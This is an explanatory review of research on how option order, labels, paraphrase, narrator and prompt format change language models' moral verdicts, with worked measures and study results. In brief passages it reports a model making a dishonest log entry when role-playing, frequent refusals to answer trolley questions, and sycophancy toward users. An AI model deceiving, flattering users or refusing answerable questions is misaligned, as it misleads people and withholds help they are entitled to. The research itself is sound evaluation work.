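# How Wording, Framing and Option Order Change the Moral Judgments of Language Models

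## Which changes to a question should leave the verdict alone

A large language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that responds to a written request (the prompt) with text. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) note in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* that millions of people ask such models for personal moral advice, and that organisations use them to moderate speech and to support medical and legal work. Many of these requests call for a verdict, which is an answer such as "permissible", "at fault" or "refuse" to a moral or policy question. Researchers have found that a verdict can reverse when someone lists the answers in another order, tells the story in the third person or adds a remark about the weather, even though the facts of the case stay the same. Anyone who wants to rely on a verdict must first decide which changes to the question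 should leave it the same, and then test whether they do.

Suppose a nurse sees that a tired colleague has given a patient the wrong vitamin tablet. The patient is unharmed. Hospital rules require staff to report every medication error, but the colleague asks the nurse to keep quiet. Is it permissible for the nurse to keep quiet? There are many ways to ask a model this question.

| Change to the question | What most readers would expect |
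|---|---|
| "Not permissible" now stands before "permissible" in the list of answers | The same verdict |
| The case arrives as bullet points | The same verdict |
| "Colleague" becomes "co-worker" | The same verdict |
| The nurse tells the story herself and asks "Am I at fault?" | Probably the same verdict, although people who tell their own story leave things out |
| An added sentence: "Everyone on the ward says I should let it go" | Hard to say: this may be gossip, or evidence of how the ward understands the rule |
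| The tablet was a blood thinner and the patient is now in intensive care | A stricter verdict, if the original one was lenient |

### Neutral edits, cues and changes of the case

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a prompt, made to see whether the verdict changes. Reordering the answers, changing the layout and replacing a word with a synonym are neutral edits. They don't change what the nurse did, knew or owed, so they give no reason for a different verdict. If a neutral edit changes the verdict, the verdict depends on something other than the case, which is a fault regardless of which verdict was better.

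Cues are harder to judge because they leave the events unchanged but may carry information about them, such as who is telling the story, what bystanders think, or how sure the narrator sounds. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) rewrote 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they acted wrongly in a quarrel. One of their edits adds the sentence "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". A model that then blames the narrator more may be giving in to social pressure, or it may be treating the opinion of people who know the narrator as evidence, as a sensible human adviser would. As van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede, edits of this type mix new moral evidence with the rhetoric used to present it, and a changed verdict alone cannot show which of the two affected the model.

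They sort the change of narrator differently, counting it among the edits that preserve the dilemma and should not change the verdict. But they acknowledge in their limitations that a third-person retelling can alter how much agency a character seems to have, how visible the intentions are and how close the reader feels to the people involved. Any of these can matter morally, which is reason enough to class the change of narrator with the cues.

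A second design shows how much a model's answer can depend on grammatical person. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a study of whether models act on their own moral judgments, presents each scenario in two versions with the same people, facts and sentence order, and with lengths within 15% of each other. One version addresses the model as the person in the story ("You are Dana") and asks it to act; the other describes Dana in the third person and asks for a judgment. In one scenario, the small open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged the honest log entry to be right, but when it played Dana it made the dishonest entry in 20 of 32 runs. Under most ethical views, the two answers should match. Still, "what should she do?" and "what do you do?" are different questions, so a mismatch between the answers is a different failing from a verdict that depends on bullet points.

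When the case itself changes in a morally relevant way, the verdict should be expected to change too. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), a study of coherence in LLM agents, gives several models a smart-home scenario at five levels of escalation and averages each result over five paraphrases. As the scenario escalates, the morally weighty choice switches from one option to the other. Claude Sonnet recommended the sale at issue in 96% of runs at the lowest level and 2% at the highest, while the recommendations of Llama and Mistral models hardly changed. An unchanged verdict needs explaining here, because a model that gives the same answer to two materially different cases has missed the difference between them.

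### Why the sorting is itself a moral judgment

Nobody can tell from the text alone which group an edit belongs to, even when the edit only swaps synonyms. In the nurse's case, "colleague" and "co-worker" are interchangeable, but "report" and "inform on" are not, because "inform on" implies disapproval of the act. Anyone who treats two wordings as equivalent is therefore judging that the difference between them has no moral weight.

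Published test sets contain edits that a careful reader could dispute. One surface edit that van Nuenen and Sachdeva print as an example comes from a post about body image. The program that generated the variants deleted an opening sentence giving the narrator's height, age and weight. At least three of the four models changed their verdict, and they were not obviously wrong to do so. The researchers checked for such problems. Two reviewers read 100 altered dilemmas and agreed that every one kept the core conflict, and 94% passed all five checks, which also covered coherence and unintended changes. This kind of review catches gross errors, but it cannot settle disagreements about which details matter in a dispute over someone's body.

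The problem is harder in Kilov and colleagues (2026), whose noisy test cases include details that would be morally relevant in other circumstances but not in the case at hand. Whether a detail is relevant therefore depends on the case, and judging that takes the skill the test is meant to measure. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and Guyot, 2025), an earlier study from the same research group, found several models significantly worse than humans at picking out the morally salient features among irrelevant ones. In the 2026 study, two experts validated the added details, and after 30 cases they agreed almost completely that the details were irrelevant.

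Researchers test moral verdicts for stability because the verdicts have no agreed answer key, but those tests require agreement on which changes are relevant. A sceptic could object that this only moves the dispute from verdicts to relevance. The objection has some force for cues but much less for neutral edits, because people who disagree about whether the nurse may keep quiet can still agree that bullet points have nothing to do with it.

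Stability under a neutral edit is uninformative if the edit is too weak to change any verdict, which is why Kilov and colleagues took two of their three kinds of noise from earlier experiments. Stability is also necessary for good judgment but not sufficient. A useless model that answered "not permissible" to every question would never change its verdict.

### Sampling, and four ways to measure change

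A verdict may change for reasons unrelated to the edit. A language model writes its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it draws from the model's own probabilities. A verdict is therefore one draw from a distribution, and running the same prompt again can produce a different verdict.

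**Flip rate** is the share of cases in which the verdict after a perturbation differs from the verdict before it. For N cases, with verdict v before the change and v′ after it:

flip rate = (number of cases where v′ ≠ v) / N

Some studies take the answer from a single run as the verdict, while others take the most common answer from several runs. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) study changes to the case itself in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They draw 60 answers for each version of a scenario and count a flip when the probability of an action crosses 0.5. By that rule, a move from 0.48 to 0.52 is a flip, but a move ten times as large, from 0.05 to 0.45, is not.

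**Noise floor** is the rate at which a model disagrees with itself when the identical prompt is run again. If the model gives verdict k with probability pₖ, two runs agree with probability Σ pₖ², so

noise floor = 1 − Σ pₖ²

Suppose a model gives one verdict on the nurse's case with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. Two runs with the same wording will disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A neutral edit that has no effect would therefore still show a flip rate of 32% on cases like this one.

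The noise floor depends heavily on how disagreement is counted. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each unaltered post three times and set the floor at the share of posts where the three verdicts were not all the same, which was between 4% and 13% depending on the model. For the model in the example above, this method would give a floor of 48% instead of 32%. But their flip rates compare one run of the altered post with the majority verdict of the three original runs, and by that measure an edit with no effect would produce a flip rate of only about 26%. When a model varies between two verdicts, noise alone produces a flip rate between a third and two thirds of the floor. An edit may therefore have had an effect even if its flip rate is slightly below the floor.

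**Normalized entropy** describes how widely a model's verdicts on one case spread over the possible answers. With K possible answers, and pₖ now the observed share of runs that gave answer k:

normalized entropy = −(1 / log K) × Σ pₖ log pₖ

The result is 0 when every run gives the same verdict and 1 when the runs split equally among all K answers. The forum study allows five verdicts (the narrator at fault, the other party, everyone, no one, or no verdict) and uses 15 runs. If twelve runs give one verdict and three give another, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The sum, using natural logarithms, is 0.1785 + 0.3219 = 0.5004, and dividing by log 5 = 1.609 gives about 0.31. The same split with two allowed answers would give 0.72, so entropies from studies with different numbers of allowed answers are not directly comparable.

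**Cohen's h**, named after the statistician Jacob Cohen, measures the distance between two proportions p₁ and p₂:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

The arcsine stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a given difference is harder to produce by chance. A rise from 50% to 60% gives an h of 0.20, while a rise from 5% to 15% gives 0.34. By Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The maximum is π, about 3.14. Claude Sonnet's fall from 96% to 2% in the smart-home scenario gives an h of about 2.46. Unlike the flip rate, h measures only the net change. If ten cases in a hundred change from "permissible" to "not permissible" and ten others change the other way, the flip rate is 20% but h is zero.

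### MoralChoice and the start of systematic testing

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) was the first large survey to build these concerns into its design. Its dataset, MoralChoice, holds 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, in which one action is clearly better, and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, in which neither is. (The paper gives the total as 1,767, but the parts add up to 1,367, the figure in later work such as *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026).) Each scenario describes a situation and offers two actions, at least one of which breaks one of ten rules taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" or "do not break your promises". In one low-ambiguity scenario, a lifeguard can either watch the beach or leave the post to swim with friends. In a high-ambiguity one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help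 her die.

GPT-4 drafted the low-ambiguity scenarios. Three paid annotators checked each one, and the majority decided whether one action was clearly preferable. For the high-ambiguity set, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios by hand, had an older OpenAI model produce variations, and filtered those. About 90% of the annotators lived in the United States, so "low ambiguity" means unambiguous to a fairly narrow group of people, as the researchers acknowledge.

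The researchers put every scenario to 28 models in six forms, using three question templates with the two actions in both orders. The models had to answer A or B in the first template, repeat the chosen action word for word in the second, and say yes or no to whether they preferred one action over the other in the third. The researchers sampled five answers per form for the low-ambiguity scenarios and ten for the high-ambiguity ones, at temperature 1, and matched each answer to the action it expressed, however it was phrased. With every question, they instructed the models not to reply that they could not answer.

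From these samples they estimated the marginal action likelihood, the probability that a model chooses an action, averaged over equivalent question forms and answer orders. For a scenario x, an action a and a set of question forms z:

marginal action likelihood of a = Σ p(z) × p(a | z(x))

Here z(x) is the scenario put in form z, and p(z) is the weight given to that form. Scherrer and colleagues weighted all six forms equally, but they note that the analyst is responsible for the choice of weights and that different weights can lead to different conclusions. The list of forms is also debatable. "Which of the following would you do?" and "Do you prefer this action over that one?" are close in meaning, but a strict reader might not consider them the same question.

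An average of this kind protects against mistaking a habit of answering "A" for a moral preference, but it can also hide a model's sensitivity to option order. A model that chooses each action half the time on all six forms and a model that always endorses whichever action comes first both have a marginal action likelihood of 0.5, so both look undecided by that measure alone. Yet a user who repeatedly asks the second model the question in one form will get the same firm answer each time, and will discover that it depends on the order only by reversing the options.

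The survey distinguishes these two models by splitting the uncertainty into two parts. The first is the average entropy within each question form, which shows how undecided the model is when the wording stays fixed. The second is the average divergence of the individual forms from their common mean, which shows how much the wording matters. If the forms are weighted equally, the two parts add up to the entropy of the marginal action likelihood. All of the uncertainty lies within the forms for the model without a preference, and between them for the model that follows the option order. This method requires sampling at a temperature above 0. If the software always takes the most probable token, the entropy within each form is always zero, so a model almost evenly split between two verdicts looks as certain as one with a strong preference.

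On the low-ambiguity scenarios, most models chose the action that the annotators preferred. Six small models looked uncertain when their answers were averaged across question forms, but for two different reasons. Three OpenAI models (text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001) were fairly certain within any one form but inconsistent across forms. The researchers read their answers and found that they changed with the order of the actions and with the template. Google's flan-t5-small and two small BLOOMZ models from the BigScience project were consistent across forms but uncertain within each one.

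Most models were uncertain on the high-ambiguity scenarios, as the designers had expected. But several of the larger ones, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, showed clear preferences, favoring one option over the other by roughly 80 to 20 on average. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also agreed strongly with one another. The researchers suspect that training on human preference data produced this agreement, but they did not test this.

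These results come from models that the team queried in May and June 2023, many of them tiny by present standards. Sauter and Schirmer report that newer models are more decisive on the high-ambiguity scenarios. Later papers still use parts of the method. Sauter and Schirmer keep the three templates and both orders, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) applies the entropy measure to Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and o3. It finds all four generally consistent, with o3 the most variable. That check repeated the same query six times per scenario, so it measures random variation between answers and doesn't show how the models would respond to a new wording.

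## Testing the order and labels of the answers

An order effect is a change of verdict caused by an answer's position in the list. A label effect is a change caused by the answers' names, such as "Case 1" or "(A)". Someone who asks about the nurse and offers "(A) permissible" and "(B) not permissible" has chosen an order and a pair of labels that are irrelevant to the nurse's case. MoralChoice guarded against order effects by presenting its two actions in both orders, a precaution that several later studies of moral verdicts omitted.

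### Telling a position from a label

When a prompt requires a one-word answer, the verdict depends on the probabilities that the model gives to a few tokens, such as "A" and "B". A model can favour one of these tokens whatever the options contain. It is less clear why an option's position should matter. People tend to favour the first options when they read a list and the last ones when they hear it, but *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, notes that this explanation doesn't carry over directly to a program that processes text. Researchers also disagree about whether labels or positions have the stronger effect. According to *GYROval*, the size of the bias is well established but its direction isn't. Among the experiments it reviews, one found that labels outweigh positions, another found that 43 models favoured "A" even when the experimenters shuffled the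 options, and others found a preference for the last option.

Two swaps can separate the effect of the answers' order from the effect of their labels. The table shows what three simple models would choose if the original question offered "Case 1: keep quiet" and then "Case 2: report".

| Layout | Model that prefers keeping quiet | Model that always picks "Case 1" | Model that always picks the first option |
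|---|---|---|---|
| Original: Case 1 quiet, Case 2 report | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet |
| Labels swapped: Case 2 quiet, Case 1 report | Quiet | Report | Quiet |
| Contents swapped: Case 1 report, Case 2 quiet | Quiet | Report | Report |

A choice that changes under both swaps suggests that the model favors a label, while one that changes only when the contents trade places suggests that it favors a position. A third test renames the labels, for instance from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and changes nothing else. It detects biases that vary with the labels used.

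A model's preferences for a label and for a position can also offset each other. If a model prefers both the label "Case 1" and whichever option comes last, the two preferences cancel when "Case 1" is listed first and add up when it is listed last. An experimenter who swaps only the contents of the cases would miss both preferences, because "Case 1" would always be listed first.

### What an average over both orders hides

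Suppose a model recommends reporting the error 90% of the time when "report" is listed first and 40% of the time when it is listed second. The average, 65%, is the model's preference for reporting without the effect of position. Position raises or lowers that rate by 25 points, half the difference between 90% and 40%. Showing each option equally often in each position is called counterbalancing, and it makes the position effect cancel out in the average.

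The effect still matters for users, who normally ask a question once and in one order. If a model gives a particular answer with probability 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, two runs in opposite orders disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, which is the flip rate. Two runs in the same order disagree with probability 0.18 in the first order and 0.48 in the second, so the average noise floor is 0.33. The flip rate exceeds this floor by 0.25, or (0.9 − 0.4)². For any two probabilities, the excess is the square of their difference.

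| Model | "Report" when first | "Report" when second | Average | Flip rate between orders | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady leaning | 65% | 65% | 65% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| The example above | 90% | 40% | 65% | 58% | 33% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

The average, like the marginal action likelihood, makes the last two models look equally undecided. The flip rate and the noise floor distinguish them, so researchers should report both with any averaged preference.

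### The Moral Machine dispute

The best-documented dispute about order and labels concerns the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) generated 50,000 written scenarios of the same kind, each asking which of two outcomes, "Case 1" or "Case 2", was better. The scenarios varied the potential victims' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. They also varied whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were obeying the law, and whether the car had to swerve. GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 received all 50,000, and GPT-4 received 10,000 because of the cost.

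For each feature, Takemoto calculated how much it changed a character's chance of being spared, averaged over everything else in the scenario. Most of the models, like humans, strongly favoured saving people over pets and more lives over fewer. GPT-4 showed both preferences more strongly than humans do, but PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving the smaller group, and Llama 2 was close to neutral between people and pets. When asked to explain some of its choices, PaLM 2 often wrote that fewer people would die, even where the two groups were equal in size. Takemoto reports no test with the cases in the other order.

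Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, first repeated the experiment with Llama 2 7B and found nearly identical preferences. They then gave the model the same 50,000 scenarios in three versions: with the labels swapped, with the contents swapped, and with "(A)" and "(B)" in place of "Case 1" and "Case 2". With the labels swapped, Llama 2 strongly favoured "Case 1" whatever it contained. With the new labels, it either gave no valid answer or almost always chose "(B)", and nearly all of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

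This result was odd because a model that always answers "(B)" should show no moral preferences. Across thousands of well-mixed scenarios, "(B)" would spare the young as often as the old. Oh and Demberg checked the scenarios and found that the program that generated them had not mixed them well. In the scenarios about group size, the larger group fell under Case 1 6,256 times and under Case 2 only 2,086 times. Pets, the elderly, males, the fit and people of high status also fell under Case 1 about three times in four. In the 24,831 scenarios that set passengers against pedestrians, each group always fell under the same label. On the group-size scenarios, a model that always picked Case 1 would appear to favour larger groups by 50 percentage points, and one that always picked Case 2 would appear to favour smaller groups by as much.

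The imbalance explains the reversal well, but it doesn't fully explain the original result. Under the original wording, Llama 2 chose Case 1 in only 53% of its valid answers. A bias that small, combined with the three-to-one imbalance, would produce apparent preferences of about 3 points. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), Takemoto's follow-up, reports a preference for males of more than 10 points in the same model. Something in the descriptions must therefore have affected its choices too, although the relabelling shows that a label could easily override that effect.

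Oh and Demberg then regenerated the scenarios so that each feature appeared about equally often under both labels, and tested more models. Two versions of the open model OLMo picked Case 2 in 99% and 96% of scenarios and showed almost no preference on most features. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had more consistent preferences, but on many features these differed substantially from those in the 2024 study. GPT-4 still chose Case 2 more often than Case 1 (59% to 33%).

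The researchers tested the altered prompts only on four open models. The table shows the share of valid answers that differed from those given under the original wording.

| Model | Labels swapped | Contents swapped | Labels renamed "(A)" and "(B)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 10% | 78% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 43% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 19% | 20% |

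Mistral's choice changed mostly when the contents moved, which fits a preference for a position better than the preference for a particular label that Oh and Demberg infer. A label preference would have changed the choice under both swaps. Llama 3.1 70B's choice, by contrast, changed more when the labels moved. Its preferences for a position and for a label may have cancelled each other out in the ordinary layouts. Oh and Demberg suggest instead that models may rarely have seen a list in training that puts the second label before the first. The flip rates also include some random variation because the team sampled at temperature 0.6, and they don't report how much variation to expect from sampling alone.

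Order mattered much less where the model had a clear preference. In a subset of about 1,000 scenarios per feature, in which only that feature differed, swapping the contents changed Llama 3.1 70B's verdict in 4% of the choices between people and pets and 16% of those between more and fewer lives. For sex it changed 76%, and for fitness 78%. (These figures count a case as changed if either the swapped version or its "(A)/(B)" equivalent differed from the original.)

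A further test removed the dilemma by offering one case in which the car killed the pedestrians and another in which it avoided them and nobody died. Llama 3.1 70B chose to spare them in 99.7% of the scenarios under the original wording and 97.7% under "(A)" and "(B)". Llama 2 7B did so in 91% under the original wording but only 53% under the new labels, which is about what guessing would give. So the smaller model's difficulty was partly with the answer format. The larger model's accuracy fell to 79% when "(B)" came before "(A)", and it answered correctly under all 16 prompt versions in only 65% of the scenarios.

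Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgments of language models "cannot be upheld". Their evidence is strong for Llama 2 7B but narrower for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they reran on balanced scenarios but did not test with the altered prompts. They did not test PaLM 2. The preferences for people over pets and for more lives over fewer were also the steadiest in Llama 3.1 70B. These two shared preferences may well be real in larger models, but preferences about fitness, sex or age need a counterbalanced test before anyone relies on them.

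The follow-up by bin Ahmad and Takemoto covered 52 models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, and reported that larger open models came closer to human preferences. But it kept the "Case 1" and "Case 2" prompts and the earlier method of generating scenarios, and it reports no swap of order or labels. It also doesn't cite the criticism, which had appeared only four weeks before. In its results, early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers by 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1, while a later version favoured pedestrians by the same amount. If the new scenarios still gave each group a fixed label, a model that changed only its preferred label between versions would produce the same numbers.

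### Four versions of the trolley problem

A small reordering does not always have a large effect, and it helps to compare its effect with those of other changes to the same question. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) reported that a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, chose to sacrifice the one person more often than GPT-4o did. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated their experiment in March 2026 with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the reasoning models o3-mini and o3.

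The original prompt named the trolley problem, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and required a "Yes or No" answer. The second version changed the order to "No or Yes". The third described the scenario in full, and the fourth asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. Each model answered each version of each dilemma 100 times.

Reversing "Yes or No" changed the share of "Yes" answers in the trolley case by at most 12 points. The large effects, which Himmelreich puts at 69 to 100 points, came from giving the full description and from asking about permissibility. GPT-4o answered "Yes" in 14% of runs under the original prompt, 100% with the full description and 99% when asked about permissibility. Under the original prompt, it refused or gave no clear answer in 69% of runs, so the low share of "Yes" answers doesn't mean it judged pulling the lever to be wrong. In the footbridge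 case, the full description raised o3-mini's share of "Yes" answers from 2% to 71%.

Himmelreich treats the versions as equivalent in meaning. That is fair for the reversed order but doubtful for the fourth version, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. GPT-4o-mini's answers fit this distinction, since it almost never advised pushing the man but called it permissible in 92% of runs. However, its answers may instead reflect a habit of answering "Yes" regardless of what the word means, because in the trolley case it mostly answered "Yes" even when the prompt exchanged the meanings of "Yes" and "No".

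Counting only "Yes" answers can also hide an order effect. In the footbridge case, o3-mini answered "Yes" in 2% of runs whichever word came first. But when "No" came first, its refusals fell from 86% to 52% and its "No" answers rose from 12% to 46%. Discarding the refusals would have left 14 answers when "Yes" came first and 48 when "No" did.

An experimenter who tests one order this week and the other next week could mistake a change in the model's behavior over time for an order effect. GPT-4o's share of "Yes" answers to the same trolley prompt fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, though its version number did not change. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters but could not confirm it.

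### When first place wins and when last place does

The most detailed study of the direction of order effects used choices that are mostly not moral. In *Fragile preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026) asked models to pick the strongest of several job candidates from their résumés, and the best wall colour for a child's room. Three models judged the résumés, and nine, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, judged the colours. The researchers sorted the options into four quality levels and compared only options from the same level, in every possible order.

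Models tended to choose the first option when the options were good and a later one when they were poor. Between two colours, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first at the top two quality levels and the second at the bottom two. The level at which the preference switched varied with the model and the task. With three options, some models favoured the middle one. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare each option with an implicit standard, so that a good option gains from coming first and a poor one loses. They acknowledge that this doesn't obviously explain the preference for the middle option.

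A moral dilemma usually offers two bad options, so if the same pattern held, a model would favour the last one. The study did not test that prediction, and a pattern found in choices of paint colour may not hold when a model chooses whom to harm.

Its second contribution carries over more easily. An order effect can mean that a model has no preference and uses position to break the tie, which does little harm. It can also mean that position overrides a real preference, so that the model sometimes picks the option it rates lower. Yin and colleagues call such a preference fragile and illustrate it with invented numbers. Suppose a model values option *a* at 5 and option *b* at 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2. At temperature 0, whichever option comes first wins (5.2 to 5.1 for *a*, 5.3 to 5 for *b*). Across the two orders, each option wins half the time, as it would if the model were indifferent.

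A higher temperature adds randomness to the choice. If the value of the first option varies uniformly by up to 0.4 in either direction, *a* wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and *b* wins 87.5% of the time when it does. Over both orders, *b* wins 62.5% of the choices, which reveals the model's preference for it. In this example, a majority vote over the two orders at temperature 0 only produces a tie. The researchers therefore recommend testing both orders at temperature 0 to see whether order matters, and then sampling repeatedly at temperature 1 to find the underlying preference.

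When they applied this to colours, 8 of 12 combinations of model and quality level showed a significant preference that order had hidden at temperature 0. This shows that fragile preferences exist but not how common they are, because the team deliberately chose pairs in which the winner changed with the order.

### Order tests on models of 2026

Newer models still show these effects. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast between January and April 2026, all with reasoning switched off. The models chose the morally worse of two wrongful acts, each described in one sentence. Each act broke one of seven principles, such as physical care, fairness or loyalty. The team tested all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders. They read the probabilities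 that each model gave to "1" and "2" rather than sampling answers, so random variation between runs did not affect the results.

If a model weighs the principles consistently, its choices should yield the same ranking, from worst to least bad, in both orders. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and severity level, the two orders gave different rankings, or the choices in at least one order fitted no ranking. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with matching results at three of its six levels. In one of Grok's sets, reversing the order moved violations of physical care from worst to second-mildest. The test is strict, since a ranking of seven items changes if the model reverses its choice on a single close pair, and it shows that order effects were widespread but not how large a typical one was. The swap also moved the numbers "1" and "2" from one description to the other, so the test cannot separate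 the effect of position from that of the label.

Averaging hid the problem. When Wasson and colleagues pooled all severity levels and both orders, four of the five models produced a clear ranking, with violations of physical care as the worst and disloyalty as the mildest or close to it. But anyone who used this averaged ranking to predict a single answer from GPT-5.2, DeepSeek or Grok would be relying on an order of values that the model did not show in any individual set.

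*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates the effects of answer order, answer labels and question direction ("Do you approve?" or "Do you oppose?") more fully, by varying each independently. The experiment put 20 established moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, some of them at several reasoning settings, in 1.35 million trials. Position effects were measured on a scale where always choosing the first option scores +1 and always choosing the last scores −1. On yes-or-no questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.33 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.21, both without reasoning. The two Gemini models favoured the first option. But the same model's preference could reverse when the answers had different labels, so favouring the first or last option is not a fixed trait of a model.

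*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with users, found similar results. The first option had an average advantage of only 2.1 points, and 83% of the combinations of question and model gave the same answer in all 33 draws across both orders. However, GPT-5-mini favoured the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its view openly, and the last by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no. Because the study is about sycophancy, its small average is weak evidence about hard moral dilemmas.

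Huang also offers an explanation of why clear cases look stable, with a formula for the probability that a model chooses an action:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here θ is the model's preference for the action, which Huang measured separately with numerical ratings. The strength of the pull is m, which is positive when the action is in the favoured place and negative otherwise, and s is how gradually the verdict changes with the preference. The model from the earlier example, with 90% in one order and 40% in the other, has a θ/s of about 0.9 and an m/s of about 1.3, so position affects its verdict more than its preference does. If a clearer case raised θ/s to 4 and the pull stayed the same, the two probabilities would be 99.5% and 93.7%, and the gap would shrink from 50 points to 6. Someone who tested this model only on clear cases would therefore find almost no order effect, even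 though the effect is large in close cases.

Both kinds of stability appeared in the experiment. GPT-5.4-mini, without reasoning, showed little effect even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it, which is good evidence that order and wording hardly affect it. The average effect on Gemini 3 Flash was also small, but only three dilemmas were close calls for it, and in the fitted curve that small average comes from two larger effects in opposite directions.

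More reasoning often weakened the position effect. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it shrank from −0.13 without reasoning to −0.02 at the maximum setting, although a separate bias towards one answer word persisted. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had small effects of every kind, but its verdicts were so decisive that the experiment could not establish whether a bias remained. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna favoured the affirmative verdict itself by 0.42 on the same scale. Counterbalancing the order and labels would not reveal this preference unless the question also changed direction.

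Huang also removed the list of answers, so the models stated their decisions in their own words and a second model classified each one. Two families of classifying models agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored, and they never assigned the same committed answer to opposite sides. The verdicts also correlated strongly with the separate numerical ratings (median 0.87). These results concern the form of the answer. They don't show how consistent the verdicts would be if the stories were retold, because the dilemmas were familiar ones that may have been in the models' training data and their wording never changed.

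## Testing paraphrase, narrator and prompt format

The nurse from the opening example could tell a model her story in three rushed paragraphs or in a short summary. A hospital could build the question into software that lists the permitted answers. Most experiments on option order kept the story fixed, so they can't show whether such differences matter. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied both the story and how they asked for a verdict, using the 2,939 forum posts described earlier.

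Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways. Three were surface edits that deleted a background sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant, emotionally neutral sentence, such as one about the weather. Six added a persuasion cue, a remark suggesting who was in the right. The other two retold the story, one in the third person and one in the first person without the forum's jargon. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all released in 2024 or 2025, judged every version at temperature 0.4, producing about 129,000 verdicts. The researchers excluded Gemini as a judge because models tend to favour their own text.

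In a second experiment, the researchers changed the protocol, or how they asked for a verdict. Normally the model gave its verdict and then explained it in one paragraph. In the first variant, the model gave the explanation before the verdict. In the second, the researchers moved the instructions to the system prompt, which is standing text that a developer places ahead of the user's message. In the third, the model received only the story and could reply in any form, and another model inferred the verdict from the reply.

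| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise floor | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Flip rate to expect from noise alone | 1–3% | 2–4% | 4–9% | 3–7% | 3–6% |
| Surface edits | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Persuasion cues | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Change of narrator | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
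| Explanation first | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% | 22.8% |
| Instructions in the system prompt | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% | 22.5% |
| Free-form advice | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% | 55.0% |

The noise floor is the three-run measure described earlier. The second row shows a third to two thirds of that floor and applies to the changes in the story, but not to the last three rows, which come from a different sample of posts.

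### Small edits, paraphrases and translations

Surface edits seem to have had a small but real effect on most of the models. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict after 7.3% of the edits, when noise should have produced less than 3%, so the edits changed about one verdict in twenty beyond the noise. Claude's rate is also higher than noise would produce, and Qwen's is slightly higher. Noise alone can explain only DeepSeek's rate. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits behave like noise because the average rate, 7.5%, lies within the range of the noise floors, but this compares an average over four models with a range across them. Some of the changes in verdict may even have been reasonable, as in the post about body image that lost the narrator's height and weight.

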